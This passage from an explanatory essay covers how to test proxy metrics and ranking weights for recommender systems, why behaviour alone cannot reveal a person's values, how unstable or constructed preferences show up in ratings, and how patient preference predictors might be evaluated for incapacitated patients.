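More seriously, the model leaves out long-term addiction. If a habit brings the man back to car crashes every night for a year, the method would count it as value because the habit fades slowly. The method could also undervalue things people need only once. Someone who finds a clear guide to their tax form may have no reason to return until next year.

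### Testing a proxy on past experiments

For any candidate signal, the engineers need to know whether changes that raise it also raise the target. They can check this using past A/B tests that measured both.

In the video app example, suppose the candidate proxy is minutes of viewing in the first two weeks. Three months later, 45 per cent of users who spent ten minutes a day on the app say their time was well spent, compared with 55 per cent of those who spent half an hour and 65 per cent of those who spent an hour. Minutes look like a good proxy. On these figures, a change that adds 4 per cent to a half-hour user's viewing should raise the share who say their time was well spent by about half a percentage point.

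The company then looks up eight past tests:

| Change tested | Effect on minutes (%) | Effect on "time well spent" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | +4 | −0.8 |
| More notifications | +3 | −0.7 |
| Higher weight on replies | +2 | −0.1 |
| Faster loading | +1 | +0.4 |
| Fewer repeated videos | −1 | +0.1 |
| Clickbait filter | −2 | +0.6 |
| Break reminders | −3 | +0.1 |
| No autoplay after an hour | −4 | +0.4 |

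Across the experiments, the correlation between the two effects is −0.79. They have the same sign only for faster loading. If the effects add up, a team that launched every change that raised minutes would have launched the top four and lost 1.2 points in total. It would also have rejected four changes that together would have gained 1.2 points.

The two sets of figures are consistent. People who like the app use it more, so viewing time and satisfaction are correlated across users. But the changes in the table raised viewing time mostly by making it harder to stop. An engineer deciding what to launch needs to know what happens when the app changes, so the comparison across experiments is the relevant one.

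With only eight tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.96 to −0.19, even before allowing for error in the measured effects. Future changes could also work differently. If the next ten tests are all of changes that make the app load faster, minutes may be a good guide to them.

The errors in the two measured effects can also be correlated, because each test measures both effects on the same people. If keen users happen to land in the treatment group, minutes and satisfaction both rise by luck. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, found that many of the proxies they considered had errors that correlated at about 0.6 with those in the long-term outcome. In an artificial example from the paper, the true effects correlate at only 0.2, but the errors correlate at 0.7 and have twice the variance, so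 the measured effects correlate at 0.53. Such errors push a correlation upwards, so they can't explain the negative one in the table, but they can make a useless proxy look good.

A simple remedy is to split the users in each test into two random halves, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. The random errors in the two measurements are then unrelated. Tripuraneni and colleagues instead fit a statistical model that estimates the errors and removes them.

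They also give a formula for how useful a proxy will be in a new test:

quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects)

Here r is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the outcome. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of users in the test. Suppose session surveys have r = 0.8 but are noisy, while return visits have r = 0.5 and are much easier to measure.

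| Proxy | r | Noise ratio, small test | Quality, small test | Quality, test ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session surveys | 0.8 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Return visits | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Which proxy is better depends on the size of the test, and such trade-offs seem to be common. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto optimal proxy metrics*, found that proxies that were more sensitive in the short term were worse at detecting changes in the long-term outcome.

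Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on 307 A/B tests from a real recommender. On tests not used for fitting, the best combination of three proxies had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy. If effects are normally distributed around zero, a proxy of quality q has the right sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(q)/π. For a quality of 0.30, that is about 60 per cent, only modestly better than the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. Some of the errors will be harmless because the changes involved have little effect, but one good result on such a proxy isn't conclusive.

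### Predicting a slow outcome from quick ones

A company without many past experiments can build a surrogate index, a method developed by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang. Analysts use historical records to fit a model that predicts the slow outcome from several early signals. They then run a short experiment, predict the outcome for each user, and compare the average predictions in the two groups.

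The video app might find that each active day in the first two weeks adds 1 percentage point to the chance that someone later calls their time well spent, and that each extra percentage point in the share of sessions they rate as good adds 0.3 points. Suppose autoplay adds half an active day and lowers the share of good sessions by 1 point. The index predicts a gain of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points in that chance.

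This is right only if the early signals capture everything that autoplay does to the outcome. Once we know a person's active days and session ratings, also knowing whether they had autoplay must not improve our prediction of their answer in three months. If autoplay also makes people lose sleep, and they connect the two only after several weeks, the outcome might fall by a further 1 point that neither signal reflects. The true effect would then be −0.8, as in the table of past tests. The relation between the signals and the outcome must also be the same in the experiment as in the historical records.

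A longer list of signals makes the assumption more believable, but the short experiment can't verify it. The company has to let some experiments run for the full three months and compare the index's predictions with what users eventually say.

Sometimes the slow outcome is available by the end of a test but is too noisy to use alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes deciding by a weighted average of the two estimated effects:

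a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the outcome

The best weight on the proxy falls as the test gets larger. Chou applied this weighting to 15 A/B tests at Netflix with 50 treatment groups, using clicks as the proxy for plays. Effects on clicks were about 12 times their typical standard error, while effects on plays were only twice theirs. In a typical test, with 5 million people per group, the best weights were 52 per cent on clicks and 48 per cent on plays. With fewer than about 2 million people per group, all the weight went to clicks, and with 25 million, about 90 per cent went to plays.

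Chou's simulations also show why relying on a proxy alone is risky. Larger tests can detect even a tiny rise in the proxy, so they produce more false positives, meaning approved changes that have no effect on the outcome. Unless the proxy and the outcome are perfectly aligned, the false positive rate in this model climbs from 5 per cent towards 50 as the test grows.

The Netflix application brings decisions closer to another form of engagement, plays. A company could use the same method with a survey as its outcome, though it would probably need to put even more weight on the proxy.

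### Setting the weights

Once several signals have passed, the engineers must decide how much weight to give each in the scoring formula. *Choosing the Right Weights*, by Milli and colleagues, analyzes this choice for two creators competing for the top place in a user's feed, using three properties of a signal. Its faithfulness is how much higher the signal is, on average, for the item the user values more. Its noise is the variance of the model's predictions of the signal. Its robustness is how hard it is for creators to inflate the signal without improving the item.

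For the user, the best weight on each signal is proportional to

faithfulness / variance

Suppose predicted survey answers have a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09, while predicted likes have a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The ratios of faithfulness to variance are 6.7 and 20, so likes should get three-quarters of the weight even though they are only a third as faithful. With these weights, the better item comes first 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 94.1 per cent when weighting by faithfulness alone and 92.1 per cent when using only the survey. If the platform collected enough answers to cut the survey's variance to a tenth, the survey should get 77 per cent of the weight. Paying for more survey data can therefore be more useful than debating the weights.

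A signal's robustness to gaming doesn't appear in the formula because the model assumes that both creators have the same costs and put the same effort into gaming the signals, so their efforts cancel out. The user sees the same ranking as before, and only the creators lose, by wasting effort. But some real creators are far more willing to write clickbait than others, and then their efforts don't cancel out. Milli and colleagues also note that the result fails when the effort makes the item better. An engineer would be wise to reduce the weight on a signal that is easy to fake, even though the formula doesn't call for it.

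They tested the rule on data about 70 million links shared on Facebook, using the six reactions available in 2017. It put most weight on "love" and "wow", whereas weighting by faithfulness alone favoured "love" and "like". The rule's rankings had more value than those from faithfulness alone or from Facebook's own weights on these reactions. However, the researchers defined value by how closely each reaction correlated with "love", so this result depends on trusting "love" as an anchor. The rule's top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources, which is more persuasive because the researchers used neither measure to set the weights. No user saw the new rankings, so we don't know how people and publishers would have responded.

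### What it costs in retention

The disclosures that Cunningham and colleagues collected suggest that retention, meaning that people keep choosing to use a platform, can eventually rise when the platform gives up some engagement, even though companies worry that a feed with less engagement will lose users.

When YouTube reduced the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-like, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed many of the quality terms, including the ones against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Platforms typically run launch experiments for one or two weeks, which in both cases would have favoured the version that led to lower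 engagement in the long run.

There is less evidence on surveys. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. They relied heavily on leaks and companies' own accounts. Companies have little reason to publicise a quality measure that drove people away, so successes are probably over-represented.

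Requiring every improvement to raise retention would also be a mistake. If a better feed lets the man in bed stop after twenty minutes and go to sleep, his usage may fall permanently, which is the intended result. A company that means to serve its users should decide before the test how much usage it will give up for a given gain in the target. Otherwise it will be tempted to dismiss the survey as flawed whenever the results conflict with usage.

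### Watching for drift

A signal that passed every test can fail once the system ranks by it, for the reasons behind Goodhart's law. Organised groups also abuse controls by reporting or hiding posts to bury them for everybody else, and some platforms limit how much such signals can count. If people abused Twitter's anchor in this way, pressing "See less often" would no longer mean that a person didn't value the notification, and every estimate that depended on it would be wrong.

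The platform should therefore keep collecting evidence that it leaves out of the ranking model's training data. Suppose the model predicts that users will say yes to 60 per cent of its top-ranked items, and each month the platform asks a new random sample of users and gets 1,000 answers. The share who say yes is 59 per cent in the first month, 57 in the third and 52 in the sixth. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the first two results could be chance, but the last is five standard errors below the prediction. Retraining on recent answers may close the gap. If it soon returns, creators have probably learned to game the signal, and the platform should give that signal less weight.

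The company should also keep a random group of users on the old formula for a year or more, so that it can see slow effects like the one at Facebook. According to American Express' *From Clicks to Trust* (2026), quiet disengagement is often the first sign that a system optimised for engagement is working against its goals. Disengagement is worth tracking, but it would miss the man in bed, because he comes back every night.

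## Deciding what a model of one person should be right about

A platform can check its predictions of survey answers on average by asking a new sample of users each month. A preference model makes claims about one person, often about choices that nobody has recorded. Before anyone can test it, its designer has to decide what it should be right about. A model of the man in bed might predict any of these:

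- his next action, such as whether he will tap on another car crash
- his answer to a question, such as what he would tick in tomorrow's survey
- his choice after reflection, such as the evening he would plan on a free Sunday
- his choice in a situation he has never faced, such as what he would watch while sitting up with a newborn baby

The first three answers would be car crashes, science documentaries, and comedy followed by sleep, and nobody knows the fourth. A claim of 90 per cent accuracy therefore means little until the designer explains what the model predicted and where the right answers came from.

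### Four reasons for having no right answer

We can check a prediction of the man's next action against the log, and a prediction of his answer to a question against a survey. Other predictions may have no ground truth to check against, and which tests we can still use depends on why it is missing.

| Why there is no right answer to check | Example | Tests that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The choice has not arisen | What he would watch with a newborn | Score the model on held-out answers (real answers kept out of its data) to similar questions; write down its prediction now and check it if the choice arises |
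| The person can no longer answer | An unconscious patient's wishes about treatment | Compare the prediction with what the person said or wrote earlier; try the same method on people who can still answer |
| The recorded choice is a doubtful sign of value | Forty minutes of car crashes | Compare the prediction with choices he made in calmer conditions, such as a time limit set in advance; ask him to review the evening later |
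| No settled preference exists | Which of two similar thumbnails he prefers | Ask him again, in different words and in a different order; check that the model is as unsure as he is |

The reasons can also combine. An unconscious patient may never have thought about the treatment that the doctors are proposing.

Collecting more behaviour helps most when the person hasn't yet faced the choice, because their similar choices are then good evidence. It helps much less when the recorded choices are in doubt.

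### Opposite values, identical behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone values. They model a person as a reward function R, which gives a value to each thing the person could do, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

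Suppose the man can either watch a clip or go to sleep, and always watches the clip. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | Value of the clip | Value of sleep | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Takes the option he values more |
| Perverse | −1 | 1 | Takes the option he values less |
| Habitual | 0 | 0 | Watches the clip whatever it is worth |

Watching him make more choices doesn't show whether the rational account or the perverse one is right. Suppose a planner p turns values R into behaviour, and let −p be the planner that treats any set of values as p would treat their negatives. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both his values and the way he chooses leaves his behaviour unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict what he will do in every situation, so no test of next actions could reveal a wrong choice between the two accounts.

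If a recommender serves the clip and the perverse account is true, the man gets −1 when he could have had 1, a loss of 2. Choosing between the clip and sleep by coin toss limits his expected loss to 1 under either account. This is the best guarantee available here, and Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a more general theorem showing that, whatever a system does, some set of values makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

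Few people choose perversely, but opposite values can also lead to the same action when an observer doesn't know what someone believes. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She might want money and think her hand is better because of the odds, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his hand is better because he seems confident. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would show which she wants, but only if we assume that she then acts on that goal.

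Researchers can also infer people's beliefs from their choices. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is easier when the researchers already know the rewards, as in a game where winning counts as 1 and losing as 0.

### What stays unknown about a sensible chooser

Assuming that the man is nearly rational removes much of the uncertainty, but not all of it. In the usual preference model, his choices show only the difference between the values of two options. If he picks the clip over sleep 88 per cent of the time, the values could be 2 and 0, or −98 and −100. He prefers the clip either way, but we can't tell whether his evening is pleasant or miserable.

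Sequences of choices add another ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even complete records of a near-rational person's behaviour determine the rewards only up to a term that depends on the person's situation. For example, a model could add 5 to the value of opening the app and subtract 5 from the value of leaving it. Ignoring discounting, these changes cancel over any complete visit, so the model predicts the same behaviour but differs greatly on which moments the person enjoys. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing a rational person in sufficiently varied situations can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Such observations are not guaranteed to resolve the ambiguity about an irrational person.

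Missing facts can distort the learned values too. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a model may mistake beliefs or constraints for rewards. For example, it might infer that a commuter prefers buses if the data don't show that her car had broken down.

### Why simplicity does not decide

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing the sign of both takes only a few extra characters, so the rational and perverse accounts are about equally simple.

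The habitual account is even simpler, or close to it, because it needs little more than a program for the man's behaviour. An account in which he values only doing exactly what he does also needs little more than that program. A realistic account would also have to specify which of his choices are mistakes, and how large they are. For example, in one experiment, how much people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of a person would have to include the strength of this bias, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such details make the realistic account longer than the degenerate ones, but they don't prove it.

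Critics reply that the argument would also undermine physics. One can always "explain" the history of the universe with a law that lists every event, and physicists don't take this as a reason to give up on simple laws. The critics add that a complicated account of human values could still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, if values and planning are what produce it.

This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't help with the reversed signs, since the perverse account would be almost as short as the true one. The ambiguity also matters less in physics, where two theories that agree about every possible observation are usually interchangeable for practical purposes. Two accounts of the man can agree about everything he does and still imply opposite ways of helping him.

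### What added assumptions do

Observation alone cannot establish what people value or which of their choices are mistakes, so observers have to assume something about one or the other. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Assuming that people usually choose what they value more is enough to rule out the perverse account. The standard preference model already includes this assumption, since it treats more frequent choices as more valued. The assumption is reasonable for many choices, but it also makes every car crash the man watches count as evidence that he values car crashes.

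It is hardest to choose between accounts that both make him fairly sensible. He might always value comedy and sleep but choose badly when he is tired, or he might value comedy by day and car crashes by night and choose well throughout. Both accounts fit the log, so the designer has to decide whether tiredness changes what he values or only how well he pursues it. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulated an answer by treating the reflective self's preferences as the ones that count.

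*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews results showing that a wrong model of how people choose almost always leads to wrong inferred rewards, and that in some settings a tiny error in that model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the rewards. The paper proposes learning how behaviour relates to rewards from examples instead. A network trained on behaviour paired with known rewards learned to infer the goal even from bad attempts to reach it. It came close to the best possible score on an existing benchmark of suboptimal behaviour and also did well on simulated robot tasks.

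For a recommender, the examples could be logs of people's evenings, each paired with the person's later verdict on that evening. The model might then learn that forty minutes of rapid tapping at midnight usually gets a bad verdict. This still assumes that the verdict is right. The method also requires the behaviour in training to be of the same kind as the behaviour in use, so verdicts on Saturday afternoons could mislead the model about weekday nights.

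### Preferences that form when someone asks

The man discussed so far has values, even if nobody could infer them from his behaviour, but sometimes a person has no settled preference for a model to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on psychology and survey research to distinguish two such cases.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers were only weakly related to their answers to the same question months later. Survey researchers later found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers.

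A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The considerations may be real, but the answer depends on which of them the question brings up. For example, people choose differently when told of a "90 per cent survival rate" than when told of a "10 per cent mortality rate", and some choose A over B but rate B higher.

Suppose a woman has ten thoughts about whether her feed should carry more political news, six in favour and four against, and answers according to whichever occurs to her first. She says yes 60 per cent of the time, and if someone asks her twice, her answers match only 52 per cent of the time. A model that gives a 60 per cent chance of a yes is exactly right about her, even though no model can predict her individual answers with more than 60 per cent accuracy on average.

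Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak preference for it. But the same percentage could come from someone weighing real considerations or from someone reacting to the wording. A tester can find out which by changing the wording while keeping the substance the same.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and proposes that all preferences arise in this way, from memories, social context and a sense of identity. It mainly criticises the usual methods of inferring values from behaviour for assuming a fixed reward function. If the theory is right, a designer cannot discover the man's one true set of values and must decide which of his judgements to respect. But people have some very stable preferences, and a model can predict those well whatever produced them.

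### Checking for a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to produce responses that people rate highly. They argue that many of these ratings may not reflect genuine preferences. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests differed only in wording, 16.7 per cent of the pairs of ratings were more than 30 points apart.

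The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange in PRISM differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors such as not reading the response, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't describe ratings in general, because the sample contained only inconsistent ones. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange. The paper doesn't reliably show how common such inconsistency is, because it gives rates of both 19.9 and 54.9 per cent for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, based on very different numbers of pairs.

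Most datasets never ask anyone the same question twice. For these, Ghafouri and colleagues propose an inconsistency ratio, calculated for one person and one topic:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the topic / average variance of random groups of the same size from all of the person's ratings

A ratio well below 1 suggests a stable preference. A ratio near 1 suggests a weak preference or none, because grouping the ratings by topic is no more informative than grouping them at random. A ratio well above 1 suggests marked instability. The researchers require at least five ratings per topic.

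Suppose random groups of five from a viewer's ratings have an average variance of 400.

| Topic | Ratings | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 70, 75, 80, 72, 78 | 17 | 0.04 |
| Politics | 25, 75, 50, 65, 35 | 425 | 1.06 |

The viewer seems to have a settled liking for cooking videos and no settled view of political ones, though she may love careful political interviews and hate shouting matches, in which case her ratings vary because the videos do. A low ratio doesn't always mean a settled preference either, since someone who gives 50 to every video about a subject they have never thought about will get a ratio of zero. So a high or low ratio is best treated as a reason to show the viewer some of the same videos again.

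In PluriHarms, most people's average ratio was below 1, so their ratings had at least some structure. The ratio varied more between topics than between people, and age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted it, so it makes more sense for a designer to calculate it for each topic than to try to identify unreliable people. Less consistent raters also judged the requests less harmful, by about 13 points on average, so their inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out in a large sample. But some of this difference may come from the scale, because someone who rates everything in a dangerous topic close to 100 will automatically look consistent.

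Consistency checks can't detect when a person consistently answers a different question from the one the designer meant. If a man always takes "worth your time" to mean "educational", his answers will be stable and his model may predict them perfectly, but he will keep getting documentaries he doesn't enjoy.

### Definite answers to open questions

A digital twin should be able to report that a person has no settled preference, or that the available information doesn't reveal one. Language models are often bad at this. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B questions about sets of ranked preferences, including some questions that the rankings could not answer. The models did much worse on these than on matched answerable questions, and in several settings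 they almost never got the unanswerable ones right.

Suppose someone ranks comedy first, science second, cooking third and football fourth. The ranking doesn't settle whether they would rather have comedy and football or science and cooking, because it doesn't show how much more they like comedy than science. In comparisons like this, all four models nearly always chose the set containing the top-ranked item, even when that set had only one item and the other had twenty. Their answers rarely mentioned that this choice relied on an assumption.

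When the researchers supplied only some of the comparisons between items, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often concluded that two items were incomparable even though a definite answer followed from the comparisons given. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an option generally helped, but it led Claude to choose that for some questions that did have an answer.

These were logic problems about invented rankings, so they are only indirect evidence about twins of real people. But they suggest that a test of a twin should include questions the person cannot settle, and should score them separately. Suppose the man answers 100 questions the same way every time and wavers on another 100. A twin that always gives a definite answer might score 80, all on the settled questions. A twin that always answers "undecided" would score 100, all on the unsettled ones, so it would have the higher total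 even though it contains no information about his preferences.

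## Testing when the person cannot answer

The simplest check on a preference model is to compare its predictions with held-out answers, but this requires someone who can give those answers, and hospital patients often cannot. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that when a key medical decision is due, between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to make it. For nearly twenty years, doctors and philosophers have debated whether a statistical model could predict what such patients would choose, and how anyone would know if it was right.

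*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. She survived with a severe brain injury, and six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state, dependent on artificial nutrition and hydration. She had left no instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted the treatment to continue.

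### Deciding as the patient would have decided

Relatives in this position are usually supposed to use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would make if she could. Funer and Hempeler set out the usual order of priority. If the patient stated her wishes in advance, those come first. Otherwise the surrogate decision-maker uses her values, past choices and remarks to work out what she would probably have wanted. If nothing is known about her values, the surrogate chooses what is in her best interests, judged by what a reasonable person would want.

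David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed how well surrogates predict patients' wishes in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The figures here come from a Pallimed blog post on the review, *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006). In 16 studies, patients said what they would want in hypothetical medical situations, and their surrogates predicted those answers. The predictions were right 68 per cent of the time overall, and roughly 58 to 70 per cent in particular kinds of situation. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have appointed by default.

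Earp and colleagues call surrogates only slightly better than chance, but a score of 68 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how the patients' answers were distributed. If the answers divide evenly, a coin toss would score 50 per cent, so the description seems harsh. But if 70 per cent of patients want a treatment, a surrogate who knows nothing about the patient and always says yes will score 70 per cent.

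### Predicting from similar people or from the patient's own words

The idea of a computer prediction goes back to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). Annette Rid and David Wendler developed it into a formal proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor, in 2014. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what treatment they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. They would then fit a statistical model that predicts the preferences from the characteristics. If 70 per cent of women like S said they would refuse tube feeding in her condition, the model would give a 70 per cent chance that S would refuse it.

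Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the result. It could help doctors and relatives discuss the decision, settle the decision unless a surrogate objected, or settle it unless there was a compelling reason to think the result conflicted with the patient's values.

Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind would fail to respect S, because it would rest on what other women want rather than her own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model (train it further) on a smaller body of text, such as S's emails, social media posts and health records. S could also have answered questions about treatment, or played games designed to reveal which trade-offs she would accept, while she was still well.

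This digital twin would predict which treatment S wanted, how much say she would give her family, and how sure she was about both. Developers could give medical records more influence than shopping history by repeating them more often during training. The twin might predict that S would want to continue treatment even though most women like her would not.

### What the trials have found

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had criticised the personalised predictor as too optimistic, later helped build a preference predictor. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), their team used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have on record, and the third used richer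 information about the person's preferences. Accuracy on held-out people reached 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted the participants' choices better than their partners did.

The comparison with partners is more informative than the comparison with the older figure of 68 per cent, because the partners were predicting answers from the same sample. The demographic model beat the partners, so a model can outperform a husband or wife on this question without much knowledge of the individual. Doing so is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured anyone's personal values.

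*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested whether GPT-4, now an old model, could predict a person's choices between treatments from a sample of their other choices. Its average accuracy was 70.5 per cent in the main experiment. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample choices to 64 per cent with ten, and then levelled off. The model did better when the differences between treatments were more obvious. Families probably need the most help with close decisions, so average accuracy across easy and hard questions may make a predictor look more useful than it is.

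A small trial can make a predictor look far better than surrogates. In a hypothetical trial with 12 patients, their surrogates and five questions per patient, the predictor might get 49 of the 60 answers right (82 per cent) and the surrogates 33 (55 per cent). But 60 answers from 12 people are weaker evidence than 60 answers from 60 people, because one wrong assumption about a patient can make the predictor get all five of that patient's answers wrong.

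Suppose the gap between predictor and surrogate varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average gap would run from about 8 to 46 points. To estimate the gap to within 5 points, researchers would need about 140 pairs. The surrogates in this example also do unusually badly. If they had scored the 68 per cent found in the 2006 review, the predictor's lead would have been only about 14 points. The example's result would be a good reason to run a larger trial, but it couldn't establish the size of the advantage.

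Neither the Swiss study nor the GPT-4 study tested a predictor in the care of patients who had lost capacity. Eighteen years after the original proposal, no clinic had adopted a predictor, according to *Patient preference predictors revisited*.

### People who can answer stand in for people who cannot

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics by proponents of the personalised predictor, explains why nobody can confirm a prediction about someone like S. There may be no record of what she wanted, she can't tell anyone now, and if treatment stops she will die. Even if she recovered, the illness might have changed her views. The paper therefore recommends asking competent people about carefully described situations and comparing how well surrogates and computer models predict their answers.

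Testing a method on people who can answer relies on what might be called the stand-in assumption, that the method will also work for people who cannot. Choosing between methods requires only a weaker version, that whichever method is better for the first group is also better for the second, even if its accuracy differs. But even the ranking could change. For example, a model might predict preferences better than survey participants' daughters do, but worse than a daughter who has spent three weeks at her father's bedside, because she may have heard things that the other daughters have not and that are in no file available to the model.

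Illness can change what people want. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a systematic review, found that most older patients with several long-term conditions would accept treatments such as resuscitation and ventilation in their current state of health, but fewer would when they imagined being terminally ill or dependent on others. It is reasonable to want different treatment in a worse state, so these patients may have predicted their later preferences correctly. To find out, researchers would have to ask them again after their health had declined.

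A hypothetical answer can also rest on a false belief that a doctor would correct before a real decision. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues found that older Swiss adults who overestimated survival after resuscitation were more likely to want it (*Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, 2023). A man might say yes because he thinks most people recover fully, but would say no if he knew the true rate. A model trained on such surveys could correctly predict his yes and still be wrong about his informed choice.

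Medical records leave out some people's wishes and distort others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model can't infer from a missing order whether a patient wanted resuscitation or didn't trust the doctor enough to discuss it.

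The stand-ins are not typical of all patients either. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found that most research on how these preferences change involved white older adults living at home in North America or Europe. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from the Swiss part of the same European survey, and its participants were all aged 58 or over, much older than S, who was 26.

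The philosopher Ben Schwan raised another problem by asking whether a predictor should aim at the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits the patient's values. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues prefer the patient's values. They think the predictor should not recommend withholding an intravenous drug from someone who would refuse it only because of a morbid fear of needles.

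This is close to the distinction between what the man in bed watches and what he would endorse on a Sunday. It also means the proposed test doesn't quite measure success, because a stand-in with the same fear might answer no, and a predictor that correctly discounted the fear would then be marked wrong. A better test would ask participants for their reasons, correct any factual mistakes, let them reconsider, and score the predictor against the revised answer.

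### Partial checks on the stand-in assumption

Researchers can get closer to the real situation in several ways, each with its own bias.

If a patient wrote an advance statement of her wishes before losing capacity, researchers can hide it from the model and compare the model's prediction with it. They must also remove emails that quote or discuss the statement, or the model may repeat the answer. People who write advance statements may have unusually clear views, so the model could do worse on everyone else. Many statements are also too vague to settle a particular decision.

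**People about to lose capacity.** Earp and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with preferences that researchers elicit shortly before patients lose capacity. For example, researchers could interview patients before a risky operation and compare their answers with predictions based only on older data. The answers would come from people who are actually ill, but not from those who lose capacity suddenly, as S did.

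Doctors could ask patients who recover what they would have wanted. If 90 per cent are glad they were treated, a rule that always predicts consent will score 90 per cent. This score excludes everyone who died or never regained capacity, and some of those who recovered may be judging the decision by how it turned out.

Researchers can survey the same people every few months and after events such as a hospital stay. This shows how quickly a prediction goes out of date and whether people's answers change in a pattern that a model could learn. The sickest people are the most likely to drop out, so the surveys tend to miss the changes that matter most.

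If a predictor does well on all four checks, the stand-in assumption becomes more believable, because each check has different biases. If it does well only on hypothetical questions to healthy volunteers, doctors have little reason to rely on it for someone like S.

### When people change their minds

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that together asked 5,711 patients about their wishes at least twice. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, each additional round of questions was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed.

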